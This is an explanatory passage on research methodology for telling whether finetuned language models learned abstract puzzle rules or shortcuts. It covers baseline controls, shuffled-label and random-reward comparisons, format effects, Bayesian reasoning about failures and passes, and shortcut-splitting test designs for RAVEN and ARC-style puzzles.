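A model's score before finetuning doesn't measure how close the model is to doing better. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic. After the same training with rewards for correct answers, the best run reached 8.5% from one checkpoint and 55% from the other. Two models with equal baselines may therefore gain very different amounts from the same puzzles, and the difference may have nothing to do with what the models learned from the puzzles.

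Calculating the score of a solver that ignores the puzzle also helps. In the classification part of PotARCin, where a model judges whether five pairs of grids follow a rule, Beger and colleagues calculated that always answering "invalid" would score 16.0% on their new puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 19.0% and MiniMax M2.5 scored 14.0%. Without that comparison, a reader might mistake 19.0% for evidence of a modest ability to recognise the rule.

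### Using shuffled labels

A control with shuffled labels is most useful when the score on the real labels is high. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* reports that a probe on one layer of the language model ELMo identified parts of speech about as accurately as a probe on random representations. But the ELMo probe was much worse at learning random labels, so more of its success must have come from the representations rather than the probe itself.

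Shuffled puzzle answers, unlike the fixed random labels in that study, give a model nothing consistent to learn, so they may change it differently from ordinary finetuning. A researcher could add a copy trained on answers that follow a consistent but irrelevant pattern, such as A whenever the first figure is a square and B whenever it is a circle. This copy would have to read the descriptions and connect them to an answer, but not compare the panels. If it then learned a new layout as quickly as the correctly trained copy, the benefit probably came from practice at reading the figures.

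A small gap between the correct and shuffled copies, like the one Yun and colleagues found on RAVEN, doesn't show what the model could already do before training. Reward-based training has the same problem. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the mathematics test MATH-500 by 21.4 points, nearly three-quarters of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards.

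Some of this gain may have come from memorised problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as unresolved, since other studies point to the training algorithm or to the model's general strength. For puzzles, this suggests repeating the control on a second model and testing both models on newly generated puzzles.

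Mao and colleagues trained OLMo-2 checkpoints from different points in its development, using correct rewards in some runs and random rewards in others. Early checkpoints barely improved with either. Later ones improved with correct rewards, but only weakly with random ones. Checkpoints from the final stage, when the training text included more mathematics and other selected material, sometimes improved greatly with both. These results suggest that a gain requiring correct rewards is better evidence of new learning than a gain that also appears with random ones, though the model could still have learned a shortcut.

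### Changing the puzzles

Changing only one surface feature is hard because features are often linked. Enlarging a grid, for example, also lengthens the text. A researcher can check for such side effects by making the same change to a very easy task. If a model can't copy a large grid accurately, its failure to transform one is weak evidence that it hasn't learned the rule.

Unseen generators should match the training families in difficulty, and their examples must follow the intended rule. Beger and colleagues tested their solution programs for ARC on the original examples, about 250 further pairs per task, and 50 random samples, and still found that some candidate programs implemented a slightly different rule.

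Renaming the symbols can reveal that a model has memorised their order, as shuffled alphabets did for some models. It doesn't reveal the shortcut in RAVEN's answer options, because that shortcut still works after the symbols are renamed.

Removing identifiers shows whether a model uses the information that specifies the rule but, as with TRM, doesn't show what the model has learned to do with that information. The equivalent test for a language model is to delete the worked examples from its prompt. If Gendron and colleagues' finetuned pointer model had scored the same without the solved lists, that would have confirmed that it wasn't using them.

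### More inputs and stated rules

A few extra inputs per rule may catch most unreliable successes. When Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 with new sets of questions about puzzles it had passed, it failed on 15 puzzles, and on 11 of those it failed within the first two sets. A shortcut that rarely fails could take many more inputs to expose, though.

The test should also use varied inputs, because a very simple grid may satisfy the wrong rule as well as the right one. Beger and colleagues noticed that models often produced the simplest valid pair when asked to make up an example. When the researchers excluded examples that exactly matched an existing collection of ARC pairs, the models' success at this task fell by 3.4 to 7.6 points.

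A stated rule is easiest to check when it is written as a program. Gendron and colleagues asked untuned models to write code for their list and pointer puzzles. The programs almost always ran and produced an answer, but the models had usually failed to find the right rule.

This control may not work after finetuning on bare answers. A model finetuned on thousands of single-letter answers may reply with a letter when asked for a program. In that case, a researcher can choose test inputs for which each candidate rule gives a different answer and see which rule best predicts the model's answers, including the wrong ones. This test also avoids relying on the model's own account, but it can't detect a rule that the researcher hasn't thought of.

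### How a control changes the odds

Controls make a failure more informative by making it less likely for a model that knows the rule. Suppose a researcher decides in advance that a model fails the new set if it retains less than a fifth of its gain. A model that uses a shortcut would fail 90% of the time. A model that learned the true rule would also fail 40% of the time, because the new format confuses it. These figures are invented, but they make the effect easy to calculate:

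0.90 / 0.40 = 2.25

A failure is then 2.25 times as likely from a shortcut as from the rule. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now put the probability of a shortcut at 69%, which is hardly conclusive. If controls for format cut the 40% to 5%, the ratio becomes

0.90 / 0.05 = 18

and the probability of a shortcut rises to 95%. The model and its score on the new set could be exactly the same in both cases.

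The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. Someone with good reason to think the rule four times as likely as a shortcut would still favour the rule by about 1.8 to 1 after the first failure. After the second failure, they would favour the shortcut by 4.5 to 1.

A researcher can bring the 40% down by changing how the model answers. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested models in two ways on number puzzles similar to Raven's matrices. They either had the model write the missing digits or took the available answer to which it assigned the highest probability. Models did better with the second method, and the gap was larger for smaller models and for those with less training.

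Scoring the options this way would be particularly useful for the finetuned model that got only 6.4% of nested symbolic puzzles right, because it would make invalid answers impossible. If the score rose to 70%, the low result would have been mostly due to format. If it stayed near 6%, the model would be scoring wrong options above the right one. But a list of options can introduce shortcuts of its own, as it did in RAVEN, so Hu and Frank's method is safest with repaired answer sets.

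Letting a model write out intermediate steps can also help. Millière and Rathkopf point out that models may fail to show an ability when they have to answer immediately, because they can do only a limited amount of computation before the first word. A model finetuned to give bare answers may need training examples that include the steps.

Making the new test easier can make it less informative if it also helps the shortcut. Suppose the new puzzles are so similar to the old ones that the rule fails 5% of the time, but the shortcut fails only 30% of the time. The ratio of the shortcut's failure rate to the rule's drops from 18 to 6. The best test removes the regularity and changes as little else as possible.

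A second test doesn't always add much evidence. Two failures that each provide 2.25-to-1 evidence would together provide about 5-to-1 evidence if they had unrelated causes. But if the model fails both tests because it can't handle long prompts, the second failure adds almost nothing. A second test with short prompts would be more useful.

### When a model passes

The same calculation applies when a model passes. With the improved controls, a model that knows the rule passes 95% of the time and one that uses the shortcut passes 10% of the time, so a pass favours the rule by 9.5 to 1. But if the second dataset has the same regularity as the first, a model that uses the shortcut might pass 90% of the time. The ratio is then 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, so a pass is almost no evidence for the rule. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) argues more generally that high accuracy doesn't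 establish the corresponding ability unless researchers have controlled for shallow heuristics.

Two datasets can easily share a regularity, as the different layouts in the original RAVEN do. Even independently written generators may, for example, both place the most important object near the centre of the grid.

The most direct way to test for a rule is to separate the test puzzles that a shortcut gets right from those it gets wrong. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) does this with three artificial datasets and a small network of about 3.2 million weights. In one dataset, the true rule depends on margin and debt, while the shortcut looks only at revenue. The shortcut accounts for 70% of the training examples. All 1,000 test examples follow the true rule, and the shortcut gives the right answer on half of them.

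Suppose every question in such a test has two possible answers. A solver that only uses the shortcut scores 100% on the first half and 0% on the second, and a solver that guesses scores 50% on both. Both average 50%, so you can't tell them apart by their overall scores. A solver that knows the rule but makes occasional mistakes should score about the same on both halves, provided they are equally difficult.

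RAVEN puzzles can be divided in the same way. In the hexagon puzzle, the correct answer is a large white hexagon, and "large" and "white" are also the most common values among the options. A researcher could keep the matrix and the correct answer but replace the other seven options with these hexagons:

- medium ones in red, blue, green and yellow
- red ones in tiny, huge and giant

Now the most common size is medium and the most common colour is red, so a solver that combines them picks the medium red hexagon. If the finetuned model also picked it, that would be much stronger evidence that it uses the shortcut than a lower average score would be. These options should be used only for testing, because no other option now shares the correct one's size or colour, and a model trained on many such sets could learn to look for that instead.

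A split like this works only for shortcuts that a researcher has identified. Training a network on the answer options alone, as several teams did for RAVEN, can reveal that a regularity exists before anyone knows exactly what it is.

### Reading the results together

The following table assumes that the model scored well on its original dataset and that the results held up over several training runs.

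| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Low retained gain; directly finetuned model also scores low | The new puzzles are hard for this model, whatever it learned before |
| Low retained gain; many invalid answers | Trouble with the format |
| Low retained gain; high ceiling and no trouble with the format | A shortcut, or a rule tied to the training conditions |
| Good on new puzzles from trained families, poor on unseen families of similar difficulty | The model learned particular rules or shortcuts, but not how to find new rules |
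| Good transfer, but the shuffled-label copy does almost as well after the same further training | Practice with the wording and format, or an ability the model already had |
| Good transfer only where a known shortcut agrees with the rule | A regularity shared by both datasets |
| Correct answers with an unintended stated rule | A shortcut for that puzzle, if the rule also predicts the model's other answers |
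| Intended rule stated, but wrong answers | The model found the rule but had trouble applying it |
| Good transfer on many inputs, with new symbols, and where known shortcuts fail | The intended rule, within the range tested |
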